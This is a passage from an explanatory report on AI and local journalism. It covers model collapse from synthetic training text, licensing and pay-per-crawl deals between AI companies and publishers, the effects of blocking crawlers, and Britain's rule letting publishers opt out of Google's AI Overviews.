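where d is the effective number of dimensions in the data and n is the size of the smallest sample. If d and n are equal, the gap is at least 0.22 after 10 rounds and 0.63 after 20. The damage speeds up because each model inherits the errors of the one before it and adds its own.

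Developers can avoid this outcome by continuing to train on the human text they already have. If the original page stays in the training data, the fact in the example never disappears. *The Deterministic Horizon* finds that even 1% real data changes the result qualitatively, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that repeated training stays stable when the proportion of real data is high enough.

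Researchers disagree about whether keeping old text is enough to prevent model collapse. Some studies discussed in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) found that errors stop growing when developers add synthetic text to the old data instead of replacing the old data with it. Others argue that this only delays collapse and that each round of training may need fresh human data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's improvement.

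Part of the dispute is about how to define model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) points out that definitions vary between papers, and it counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model can collapse without getting worse from one generation to the next. A developer who mixes synthetic and retained human text can therefore prevent a continuing decline and still end up with a weaker model than more human text would have produced.

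Retained text also becomes outdated. An archive of a closed newspaper preserves the tax rate in 2025, but not the rate in 2027.

Some new articles in local newspapers are wholly or partly AI-generated. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) classified 9.3% of articles this way at papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger papers. These articles may still be useful for training, because they can contain new facts, as when a reporter attends a meeting and has a model write up the notes.

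### What the 2026 loss figures show

Progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, sped up in 2026, which suggests that AI companies are not running short of useful text. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51.

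*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability given to the correct token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to a curve published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

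The size of the acceleration is open to question. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error, though Mowshowitz doubts there was one. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes the jump to OpenAI catching up after two years of failed attempts to train larger models. If that is right, technical problems rather than a lack of text held the models back, which also counts against a general shortage of text.

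Developers have also learned to get more out of the text they have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using methods and corpora from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The newer corpora were larger and more carefully filtered. Patel and Han warn that there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed supply of text, and they did not test whether synthetic text can extend that supply.

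These results make it unlikely that losing local newspapers would noticeably weaken models in general. They provide very little evidence about local knowledge, because OpenAI measured loss on its own computer code, and a model could become much better at predicting code without learning anything new about Saline County, Illinois.

### Facts that nobody recorded

AI companies can sometimes get articles that their crawlers can't reach. They can license articles from a publisher that blocks crawlers, and a library or Common Crawl may have copies of articles from a newspaper website that has shut down. But if no reporter asks why a county chose the most expensive bidder, and nobody else writes down the reason, AI companies have no text to license or retrieve. Local journalists interviewed for *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026) said that some of what they know about their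 communities isn't available online.

Public records are the best substitute for some of this reporting. Agendas, budgets, permits and court files contain many of the facts that reporters use, and models already learn from government websites. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that a significant portion of one major corpus came from .gov addresses, although much of that may be federal. But governments decide what to put online, and they release some records only when somebody requests them, as Haussamen did to confirm the secrecy agreements in New Mexico.

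Transcripts of public meeting videos could fill more of the gap. In a news desert, they would add votes and statements that no newspaper covered, provided the council films its meetings and posts the video. They would also include false statements. If a developer tells the council that a project will create 500 jobs, the transcript shows only that the developer said so, and somebody still has to check the contract.

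Residents' social media posts can be faster than either. People post about a flooded road or a closed clinic within minutes, often with photographs. Many of these posts are in private groups that crawlers can't read, and few of the people posting have time to call the county to confirm what they write.

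## Licensing deals between AI companies and local publishers

USA Today Co., Lee Enterprises and Hearst, which together own hundreds of local American newspapers, have sold AI companies some right to use their articles. Their announcements gave no prices. Most of the sums made public are from deals with national publishers, and they are small compared with those publishers' other income. A paper with one or two reporters rarely gets its own contract, so any payment usually has to come through a trade association or a program like Google's.

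### Who has signed, and for how much

*Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list for Press Gazette, gives yearly sums for a few deals. Meta pays up to $50 million a year for articles from News Corp, which publishes The Wall Street Journal. Amazon pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, or nearly 1% of the newspaper's 2024 revenue. The list describes what owners of local papers sold but gives no sums for those deals.

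| Publisher | AI company | What the AI company gets | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | Meta | Archive and new articles from American and British titles | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| The New York Times | Amazon | Articles for training, plus summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa | $20–25 million a year |
| USA Today Co. | Perplexity | Articles from USA Today and more than 200 local titles in AI answers | Shared advertising revenue and software; sum undisclosed |
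| Lee Enterprises | Perplexity | Articles in AI answers | Shared advertising revenue and software; no sum given |
| Hearst | OpenAI | Articles from 40 newspapers and more than 20 magazines in ChatGPT | No sum given |
| Associated Press | Google | A feed of current news for the Gemini chatbot | No sum given |
| Axios | OpenAI | Articles in ChatGPT, with links | Money for four local newsrooms, and software; no sum given |

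USA Today Co. also has deals with Meta and Microsoft and is suing OpenAI. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Stock Price, News & Analysis*, the company includes AI licensing in a category called "digital other", so that line in its accounts does not show what AI companies pay.

The Associated Press is a cooperative that supplies stories to its member newspapers and broadcasters. Its AI income could help a county weekly only indirectly, for instance by letting the cooperative charge members less.

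Axios is the clearest case of an AI company funding new local newsrooms. Its three-year agreement with OpenAI, signed in January 2025, helped it open in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, Alabama, bringing its local newsletters to 34 cities. Axios wants to reach 100. It is expanding in cities, where there are more advertisers, and at least one of them, Kansas City, already had a daily newspaper. The expansion does not add a reporter in Gallatin County, Illinois. Axios also planned to double its local sales staff during the expansion, and it will need other income to keep the four newsrooms open when the agreement ends.

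#### Grants and free software

Some partnerships fund newsrooms' adoption of AI instead of paying for their articles. In October 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft gave $10 million to the Lenfest Institute for Journalism so that local newsrooms could each hire a fellow for two years. The fellows were to work mainly on AI tools and business sustainability, not reporting. The first five recipients included Newsday and The Seattle Times, both of which have since sued OpenAI.

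Perplexity, an AI search company, gave publishers that joined its revenue-sharing program a free year of its business software. Newsrooms may find the software useful, but they can't use it to pay reporters. Supplying one more newsroom probably costs Perplexity little, and some newsrooms may become paying customers when the year ends.

### What the payments cover

A training license lets an AI company use articles to build a model, while a display license lets it show summaries, quotations or links in answers to users' questions. Amazon bought both from The New York Times. Le Monde let Perplexity use its articles in answers but not for training.

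Local newspapers probably have more to sell for display, since AI companies need their articles more for retrieval than for training.

Contracts also differ in how payment is calculated. A flat fee is predictable, so a publisher can use it to hire someone, while payment by use varies with what people ask. Amazon pays Reach, which publishes national and regional newspapers in Britain and Ireland, according to how much it uses Reach's articles in its Nova model and Alexa assistant. Reach's chief executive, Piers North, told staff that this gave Reach more control and a better view of how Amazon used its work.

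Paying publishers each time their stories are used could favor large publishers even if every newspaper gets the same rate. A story about a school bond could cost more to report than one about a celebrity but help answer 50 questions instead of millions.

Some deals are too small to affect a publisher's finances. Future, a British magazine publisher, said the money from its agreement with OpenAI was "not financially material".

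### Pools and marketplaces

Several companies have set aside a fixed sum for publishers and divide it based on how their articles are used. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Perplexity created a pool of $42.5 million tied to Comet Plus, a subscription that works with its Comet web browser. Publishers earn a share when Comet users read their articles, when the articles appear in the browser's AI search results, and when the browser's AI agent uses them to complete a task.

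If Perplexity divided the pool equally among the 5,419 American newspapers that Metzger counted in 2025, each would get about $7,800. To cover one reporter at the $60,000 assumed earlier, a newspaper would need 0.14% of the pool, or about one of every 700 uses, which is a lot for a county weekly competing with national publishers.

Apple announced a similar arrangement on November 30, 2026. Its voice assistant, Siri AI, will draw on current and past reporting from selected publishers. Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* reports that more than 20 are taking part. Voorhees's *Siri AI Is Getting Better at the News* lists the Associated Press, Axios, Hearst and the Los Angeles Times among them. Apple did not disclose the terms, but according to two people familiar with the deals, cited in The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers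 From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI*, it pays publishers from a set pool based on use.

A fixed pool protects the AI company from rising costs. If the number of publishers doubles and people use each publisher's articles equally, each publisher's payment halves unless the company adds money to the pool.

ProRata, a start-up, shares revenue instead. Its search engine, Gist.ai, answers questions only from licensed articles. ProRata pays publishers half of what it earns from those answers, using an algorithm to estimate each source's contribution. More than 500 publications had joined by June 2025. For every $1 million the search engine earns, they would receive an average of about $1,000 each. The percentage is generous, but the income depends on people choosing Gist.ai over Google.

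Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace lets publishers offer their articles to AI companies, which pay when they use them. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, was the first buyer, and the company wants other buyers to join. The Associated Press, USA Today Co. and the magazine publisher People Inc. were the marketplace's launch partners. A marketplace could save small papers from negotiating with each AI company separately, provided that Microsoft admits small papers and buyers want their articles.

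### Paying for each crawl

Pay-per-crawl systems charge a crawler's operator each time the crawler copies a page. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for millions of sites, introduced one in July 2025. A publisher sets a price and decides which crawlers to charge, block or let in free. When a crawler requests a page without offering to pay, Cloudflare sends back the price and a code that means "payment required". If the crawler repeats the request and accepts the price, Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the operator and passes the money to the publisher. TollBit, a start-up, directs AI crawlers to a separate entrance to the site, where their operators pay a rate the publisher sets.

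A newspaper that charges AI companies one cent per page crawled would need 6 million paid crawls a year, or 500,000 a month, to pay for a $60,000 reporter. The smaller site in the earlier example gets a million page views a month from human readers, so it would need one paid crawl for every two of those views.

One crawl can also supply many answers. Suppose a chatbot copies a council story once and uses it to answer 100 questions, and 20 of the people asking would otherwise have opened the story. At 1.5 cents a view, the newspaper loses 30 cents in advertising and earns one cent from the crawl. To break even, it would have to charge 30 cents a page, and at that price the AI company might do without the story. A fee of 0.3 cents per answer would cover the same loss, but the newspaper would have to trust the AI company to count the answers.

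These systems work only on crawlers that identify themselves or that the software can recognize.

### Google's two pilots

Google has been testing two separate ways of paying publishers.

#### The News AI pilot

Google started the first program in December 2025 with large publishers including The Guardian, Der Spiegel and The Washington Post. Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* describes tests in Google News of features including audio briefings and AI-written article overviews, which readers see before clicking through. Tobitt noted at the time that the agreements seemed to involve cash but were not licensing deals.

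The program has since become more like licensing. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026) reported in June that Google was asking participants for broad rights to their content, and that publishers who refused to allow AI training would lose the fees. By October, Google had acknowledged it was paying for the delivery and use of articles to develop AI features, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026).

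The program had 400 publications by then, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026) lists CNN, Axios and the Financial Times among the recent additions. The number of owners is probably much lower than 400, because one contract can bring in many titles. Reach's agreement, for example, covers its whole British and Irish portfolio (Abu-Fadel, *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content*, 2026). Even if all 400 were American newspapers, they would be only about 7% of the country's total.

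#### The AI contribution pilot

The second program comes closer to paying for the harm that AI Overviews might do. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google pays websites whose content contributes "significantly" to answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reports roughly 100 participants. They include many sites that don't publish news.

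Participants see their monthly earnings in Search Console and can leave the program at any time. It has appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones, perhaps because small publishers can join without negotiating, while large ones hope to get a better price in their own contracts.

Google does not explain how it calculates the payments. It decides both whether an article made a meaningful contribution and what that contribution was worth, and publishers cannot check either decision. If a newspaper's payment fell from $300 to $200 in a month, the dashboard would not show whether searchers had asked fewer questions about its county, Google had found other sources, or Google had changed the formula.

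Critics quoted by Davies and Guaglione suspect that the program exists mainly to protect Google legally. Google calls it an early test of how to reward high-quality content, which could also be true. An earlier program, Google News Showcase, distributed at least $1 billion to publishers after 2020, and many in the industry saw it as a way to win goodwill. A publisher that sees the new payments the same way should hesitate to use them to hire staff, since Google could end a pilot whenever it chose.

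### What a license might be worth to a newsroom

USA Today Co.'s revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $519.2 million, 7.4% less than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026). That is a drop of about $41 million.

If USA TODAY Co. earned 1% of its revenue from AI licenses, close to the share the New York Times gets from Amazon, it would receive $5.2 million a quarter. That would replace an eighth of the revenue it lost and exceed its quarterly net loss of $4.6 million, which Editor and Publisher reports in *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%*. Licensing on that scale can therefore determine whether a large chain makes a profit, but it can't reverse the chain's decline.

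One percent of revenue is about $22 million a year, enough to pay about 367 reporters $60,000 each. Divided among 200 local titles, it would be $110,000 per title, or fewer than two reporters. The company doesn't have to spend the money on reporting, though, and it has just announced a program to cut its costs by $100 million a year.

For a small paper, comparing license income with advertising income is more useful. The example site earns $180,000 a year from advertisements. The table is based on an assumed staff of three reporters and license income equal to 1% of advertising income. The losses are the earlier estimates for AI Overviews and include subscriptions lost in the first year.

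| | Whole site, per year | Per reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising income | $180,000 | $60,000 |
| License income at 1% of advertising | $1,800 | $600 |
| Loss to AI Overviews, low estimate | $5,000 | $1,700 |
| Loss to AI Overviews, high estimate | $21,000 | $7,000 |

Under these assumptions, the license would replace 36% of the loss in the low estimate and 9% in the high one. To replace all of the loss in the high estimate, the license would have to be worth nearly 12% of the site's advertising income. The 1% may be too high for a small site, because the Times has a famous archive and lawyers who can threaten to sue. But the Times figure comes from a single deal, and a publisher can license the same articles to several AI companies.

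### Why small publishers bargain weakly

An AI company loses very little if it fails to reach an agreement with one weekly newspaper. Even a much larger archive may not secure a deal. Mumsnet, a British forum for parents, offered OpenAI a license for more than six billion words, which a weekly publishing 20 articles of 700 words per issue would take about 8,000 years to produce. Mumsnet says OpenAI replied that it was more interested in material that was hard to find online, and the forum then began legal action.

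Contracts also cost money to negotiate, however small the publisher. If each contract took $5,000 of lawyers' and engineers' time, an AI company would spend $27 million signing one with every newspaper in the country before paying for any articles. A newspaper's own legal bill could easily exceed the value of a $1,800 license.

Competition between newsrooms lowers the price further. Suppose an AI company would pay up to $1,000 a year for reliable coverage of a city council, and a newspaper, a television station and a nonprofit site all report on it. The company needs only one of them, so if each would accept $200 rather than get nothing, they will tend to undercut each other until the price is near $200. If one site leaves its pages open, the company might use the facts from there and pay nothing.

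Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of* makes a similar point about the market as a whole, contrasting thousands of divided publishers with a handful of rich buyers. One interviewee thought that OpenAI tends to sign one publisher in each country, usually the largest. OpenAI has signed many more in the United States, including Hearst, Axios, The Washington Post and The Atlantic, and it signed the two largest newspaper groups in India. But these are all large or well-known publishers, so the pattern gives a county weekly little reason to expect a deal.

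#### The only reporter in a county

The argument about competition fails where a newspaper has no competitors. If only one reporter attends a county board's meetings, an AI company that wants to answer questions about the board can buy coverage only from that reporter's newspaper. In principle, the newspaper could charge nearly as much as the answers are worth to the company.

Licensing deals may not be worth much to local newspapers. If each person in a county of 20,000 asked an AI system five questions a year that only the local paper could answer, the paper would supply 100,000 answers. At 1.5 cents each, the amount the paper earns from advertisements on one page view, it would receive $1,500 a year. To pay for one reporter, it would have to charge 60 cents an answer.

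An AI company might value the county more highly than this. People may choose the assistant that best answers questions about their town and then use it for everything else, so a few good local answers could win a customer worth far more than 1.5 cents. But each customer would want answers about their own county, so the company would need hundreds of small newspapers to offer local answers everywhere. Large chains can supply many counties in one contract, which may be why Perplexity signed USA Today Co. and Lee instead of approaching their papers individually.

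#### Negotiating together

Small publishers can get some of the same advantage by negotiating as a group. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, has negotiated two licenses that its members can choose to accept. Each AI company negotiates once with the alliance instead of separately with hundreds of publishers. One license is with ProRata, and McClatchy was among the first members to accept it. The other, from March 2026, is with Bria, a company that makes image-generating AI. It is open to 2,200 news, magazine and digital members, and Bria will pay those who accept according to how often its customers use their content.

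*New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that publishers are trying to agree on common standards for AI licenses. Standard terms could reduce a small paper's legal costs even if it still had to negotiate its own price.

A joint license reduces contract costs more than it increases demand for the members' articles. An AI company that doesn't need the articles can refuse 2,200 publishers as easily as one. The association has more bargaining power if its members can withhold something valuable, such as nearly all the current reporting from rural counties.

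Cooperatives may bring in more from advertising than from AI for now. The Local Media Consortium runs a marketplace where advertisers can buy space on many local sites at once. According to AdExchanger, a test group of 20 to 25 publishers earned about $4 million through it in a year, an average of $160,000 to $200,000 each. That is around a hundred times the $1,800 license in the example, though some of the money may have replaced advertising the publishers would have sold anyway, and the group may include broadcasters much larger than a weekly newspaper.

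### What happened to publishers that blocked AI crawlers

A publisher has a stronger negotiating position if it can refuse access without hurting itself. Many newspapers have tried to block AI crawlers by listing them in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may copy. Crawlers can ignore the file, but the large AI companies generally say they respect it.

Zhao and Berman measured traffic to 30 large news and media sites, 24 of which eventually blocked AI crawlers, most of them in the second half of 2023. Because the sites acted at different times, Zhao and Berman could compare each site that blocked crawlers with sites that had not yet done so or never did. They ended the main analysis in May 2024 so that AI Overviews would not affect the results.

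| Traffic estimates | Change in weekly visits in the six weeks after blocking | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Similarweb, 30 large sites | −7% | −13% to −1% |
| Semrush, 30 large sites | −7% | −13% to +1% |
| Comscore household panel | −6% | −14% to +2% |
| Semrush, sites ranked 51 to 100 | −3% | −13% to +8% |
| Semrush, sites ranked 101 to 500 | +2% | −9% to +14% |

The Comscore figures come from people's recorded browsing, so the fall is probably not just crawlers dropping out of the visitor counts. Sites also did not tend to block crawlers after a week of poor traffic, which makes it less likely that falling traffic caused the blocking. Of the 24 sites, 19 changed nothing else in their robots.txt file at the time.

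Zhao and Berman also gave sites random false blocking dates and reran the analysis 50 times with each of three methods. With two of the methods, the false dates never produced a fall as large as the real dates did. The third method used only the few sites that never blocked crawlers, and its results were too scattered to show much.

The cause of the fall is harder to establish. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. This is hard to reconcile with the timing. Blocking a crawler that gathers training data affects only models trained afterward, so any effect usually takes months to appear, and few people used chatbots to look up current news in 2023. Something else that happened to these sites at about the same time could have caused the fall, and with so few sites, chance could have exaggerated the effect.

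The effect may also have been temporary. When Zhao and Berman followed the sites for longer, the estimates stayed negative but were no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

The last row is the most relevant to local newspapers. Sites ranked 101 to 500 showed no loss, although the range is wide enough to include a fall of 9%, and traffic estimates are less accurate for smaller sites. Most county weeklies are smaller than the sites in this group. The results also predate ChatGPT's search feature, and a paper that blocks that feature today loses the few readers it sends.

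If blocking reduced the example site's visits by 7% for 20 weeks, the site would lose about $4,800 in advertising revenue, more than twice the yearly license fee in the table. If blocking has almost no effect on visits, as the results for smaller sites suggest, the site could keep blocking indefinitely. Zhao and Berman note that some publishers may accept a short-term loss to strengthen their position in later negotiations. A national newspaper whose absence users would notice has a reason to do this, and a large group of local papers acting together might too. A single weekly has less leverage and might never hear from AI companies even if it blocked all their crawlers.

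## Opt-out rules, lawsuits and laws that make platforms pay

A newspaper can block OpenAI's crawler without losing its place in Google's results. Until 2026, it could not keep its pages out of Google's AI Overviews without hurting its visibility in ordinary search, because Google used the same crawler for both. Britain's competition regulator ordered Google in June 2026 to let publishers refuse AI Overviews separately, and Google extended its new control to the rest of the world on August 31. Many publishers have not yet used it, partly because Google can often write the same summary from another site.

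### What publishers could do before

A publisher could add a "noindex" tag, which removes a page from Google Search. A site that gets a third of its visits from search would have given up that third to avoid losing an estimated 1% to 6% of its visits to Overviews.

The less drastic "nosnippet" tag kept a page's text out of Overviews, but it also removed the extract beneath the page's link in ordinary results, so searchers had less reason to click.

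The third tool, Google-Extended, is a setting in a site's robots.txt file that limits the use of the site's pages to train Google's models. According to Search Engine Journal, it did not control whether a page could appear in AI Overviews or AI Mode. A headline in Press Gazette's *How Google forced publishers to accept AI Overviews* called AI scraping the "price of appearing in search".

### Britain's rule

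The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 allows the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to designate a company as having strategic market status in a digital activity and then impose rules on that activity, called conduct requirements. The CMA doesn't first have to prove that the company broke the law, but each rule must be proportionate and must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency.

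| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 10, 2025 | The CMA designates Google in general search |
| January 28, 2026 | The CMA proposes a rule on publishers' content |
| June 3, 2026 | The CMA imposes the final rule, and Google starts testing its control in Britain that week |
| August 31, 2026 | Google offers the control worldwide |
| December 3, 2026 | Deadline for most of the rule, including data on clicks |
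| March 3, 2027 | Deadline for letting publishers withhold single pages |

The January proposal would have let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews and out of training for AI models outside search, according to *The UK digital markets regime in action*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys. The final version, set out in the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), also covers fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on selected text. Publishers had warned that Google could otherwise fine-tune its search models on pages it was no longer allowed to retrieve.

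Google must also tell publishers how often their pages appear in its AI features and how often people click on them. It must label visits from those features, so that a newspaper can check whether these readers stay longer or subscribe more often. That would help test Google's claim that Overviews send "higher-quality clicks". The rule also requires clear and accurate attribution, with a way for searchers to reach the source.

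The CMA bars Google from lowering a site's ordinary ranking because its owner opted out. Some publishers might have feared that Google would punish them in other countries for using the control in Britain, so the CMA banned that too.

#### What Google and the publishers disputed

Google argued that controls for single pages would force it to crawl sites more often and make search results inconsistent. The CMA saw no evidence that extra crawling was necessary and pointed out that Google already offers page-by-page settings for other purposes. It gave Google nine months instead of six to build the new controls.

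Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler themselves and see what each one collected. The CMA concluded that this would work about as well as better controls but cost more, because Google's main crawler accounts for about half of all crawling on the web. It also argued that, even with separate crawlers, Google's use of the pages it collected would still need to be checked.

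Publishers also asked for separate opt-outs for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA decided these would make the controls too complicated, so a publisher can only opt out of both features together.

Even if a publisher opts out, the rule does not require Google to remove articles it has already used to train its models, and Google may still use articles in open-source datasets. It may not get around the opt-out by paying another company to crawl the site.

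The biggest omission from the CMA's opt-out rules is payment. Some respondents said that publishers could not afford to leave the Overviews and that the CMA should therefore move faster on fair terms, including price. The CMA expects the opt-out to put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals". It has promised to monitor this and consider further measures if necessary.

#### Where it applies

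The British rule protects publishers in any country, but only for AI answers shown to people in Britain. A weekly newspaper in Illinois therefore has a legal right to keep its articles out of summaries shown in Britain, where almost none of its readers live. It can also keep them out of summaries shown in the United States because Google chose to offer the same control there, but the British rule would not stop Google from withdrawing it.

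### How Google's control works

Site owners can choose in Search Console whether to include or exclude their site's links and content. Every site is included by default. Google's *Search generative AI control* says an exclusion generally takes effect within a few days.

An excluded site no longer supplies text or links to AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Overviews in Google Discover, and it gets no visits from them. It stays in ordinary search results, and Google can still use its pages to improve search in general, for instance to help its systems understand the language of queries. The switch does not affect training, so a publisher that wants to refuse that too must also set Google-Extended.

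A publisher can already apply the switch to part of a site. If a newspaper keeps its guides in one folder and its council reports in another, it can register each folder separately in Search Console and exclude only the guides. Many newspapers might start with their guides, since informational pages lost the most clicks in the browser experiment. A site that stores everything in one folder will have to wait for page-level controls.

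Google also warns that content from other sites will still appear in its AI features and may resemble the excluded site's own.

#### Why publishers are waiting

Charlotte Tobitt's report on a July 2026 panel discussion was headlined *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*. By autumn, most publishers interviewed for a Digiday article were still undecided. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company owns the product-review site Trusted Reviews (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*).

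Dicker's reason was that Google had told publishers how often their pages appeared in its AI features, but not how many visits resulted. Southern (2026) had pointed out the same problem in June in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*. Google had until December 3 to give British publishers the figures and had not confirmed whether publishers elsewhere would get them. The deadline also fell just after Black Friday, when a site that earns commissions on sales would be reluctant to experiment.

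David Buttle, who founded the publishers' coalition SPUR, thinks Google is trying to send just enough visitors to keep publishers from leaving. Google has made the links in its AI features more prominent and has added carousels of recent articles. It may have made those changes just to improve search for users, but either way, publishers now give up more visitors if they opt out.

A newspaper will be able to use the click data to see how many visits it would lose from links inside Overviews, but not how many it would gain if the Overviews disappeared, because that depends on what other publishers do.

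### Two newspapers in the same town

Suppose two papers, the Courier and the Argus, cover the same town, and people search for a story that both have reported. Each paper would get 100 clicks without an Overview and 60 with one, the same 40% drop as in the browser experiment. If only one paper opts out, Google writes the Overview from the other's article. The paper that opted out loses its link in the Overview and gets 58 clicks, while the one that stayed in gets 62.

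| | The Argus stays | The Argus leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **The Courier stays** | Courier 60, Argus 60 | Courier 62, Argus 58 |
| **The Courier leaves** | Courier 58, Argus 62 | Courier 100, Argus 100 |

If both papers stay, neither gains by leaving on its own, because its clicks would fall from 60 to 58. If both leave, neither gains by going back, because its clicks would fall from 100 to 62. Both outcomes are therefore stable, although each paper gets two-thirds more clicks when both leave. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Each paper needs some confidence that the other will leave, but neither has to make a sacrifice for the other.

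In this example, the Courier loses two clicks by opting out if the Argus stays in and gains 38 if the Argus also opts out, so it should opt out if it sees more than a 5% chance that the Argus will do the same. It could even go first, because once the Argus noticed, it could raise its own clicks from 62 to 100 by opting out too.

Real towns have more than two sources. A television station, the BBC, the council's website or a national paper that copied the story could each supply enough information for the Overview to appear. Suppose ten sites have the same facts, the gains and losses are as before, and each site decides independently. The Courier then gains only if all nine others leave. For a 5% chance of that, each of them would need to be about 72% likely to leave, and a council has no reason to leave because it doesn't earn money from clicks.

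The two-click loss is also a guess. Links inside Overviews produced about 8% of clicks in the browser experiment. If a paper that left Overviews lost 8% of its 60 clicks, or about five, and recovered none through ordinary results, the required chance in the two-paper case would rise from 5% to about 12%.

This means a trial by a single newspaper would be misleading. If the Courier opted out for a month while every other site stayed in, its clicks would fall from 60 to 58, and its managers might conclude that opting out doesn't work. But the trial would have measured only the effect of opting out alone. A useful trial would need most of the sites that cover the town to exclude their coverage of the same subjects for the same few weeks.

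Competing newspapers that agreed to opt out together might break competition law, which often forbids rivals from jointly refusing to supply a customer. A chain that owns both papers can decide for both, so the concentration of ownership that shrank many newsrooms could make opting out easier.

#### A town's only newspaper

If the Courier is the only source for a story, it can opt out without waiting for other publishers. Opting out removes the text that the Overview depends on, and the Courier's clicks could rise from 60 to 100.

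If a local publisher opts out, Google may still write an Overview from weaker material. Aubin Le Quere audited AI search summaries across more than 3,000 American counties and found that Google generates them at very high rates even where little local information exists. In counties with fewer resources, the summaries relied disproportionately on databases and aggregators rather than local news or government sources. Chatbots often bypass local publishers too, even on councils and crime, according to research described by Waugh (2026) in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*.

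If the Overview survived, the Courier would get 58 clicks and its readers would get a worse answer. On clicks alone, the paper should still opt out if the chance that the Overview will disappear is more than about 5%. That chance is probably high for an investigation into a road contract and close to zero for school term dates, which the school publishes itself. Controls for single pages would let the paper withhold the investigation but not the term dates, so they may matter more to a town's only newspaper than to a national one.

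### The Manchester Evening News

Sarah Lester, editor of the Manchester Evening News, described the problem from a local newsroom's perspective in a speech at Parliament in November 2026. *Manchester Evening News editor says Google AI summaries hurt local journalism* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarizes a shortened version of the speech that Press Gazette published. Only some of Lester's complaints concern AI.

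Her main example was the 2025 attack on Heaton Park Synagogue in Manchester. The paper had 28 journalists working on the story, and more than 10,000 websites linked to its reporting, but she said its coverage appeared on page eight of Google's results, behind foreign publications that had used agency copy. Google later apologized, which lends weight to her account. But her complaint is about ranking, so opting out of AI Overviews would not fix it. Another British rule, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), might help. Imposed on June 17, it requires Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria.

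Lester also said that Google writes summaries from her paper's stories, so people can get the information without visiting its site. The randomized experiment supports her account of how summaries reduce visits, but she gave no measurement of the visits her paper had lost. MediaCat's *‘The BBC is really damaging the local news sector’* reports that Piers North of Reach, which owns her paper, mainly blames a fall in traffic from Google for the company's revenue problems. That fall would include the effects of changes in ranking and in Google Discover as well as Overviews.

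Her third target was the BBC, which has expanded its local news online. She cited an estimate by the regulator Ofcom that the expansion would have an effect of 1% to 2% on local publishers, and another, whose source she did not identify, that it costs the industry about £12 million a year. Ofcom's range is near the low end of the 1% to 6% of visits that Overviews might remove, though the two percentages may not measure the same thing. If both estimates are roughly right, neither effect is large enough to explain a severe decline.

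Reach's advertising model had already gone several years without producing growth when the Manchester Evening News introduced a paywall in November 2025, according to *Manchester Evening News editor ‘fed up of playing algorithmic games’* (Tobitt, 2025). The paywall could itself reduce page views, which makes the paper's later traffic harder to interpret.

Lester, whose company Reach has AI agreements with Amazon and Google, argued that licensing fees do not necessarily make up for changes in how people search. Tobitt's July article carried the summary "New Google deals mean publishers can't opt out of AI indexing." If Reach's contract with Google has such a term, the Manchester Evening News may be unable to use the control that the CMA secured.

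### The European and American cases

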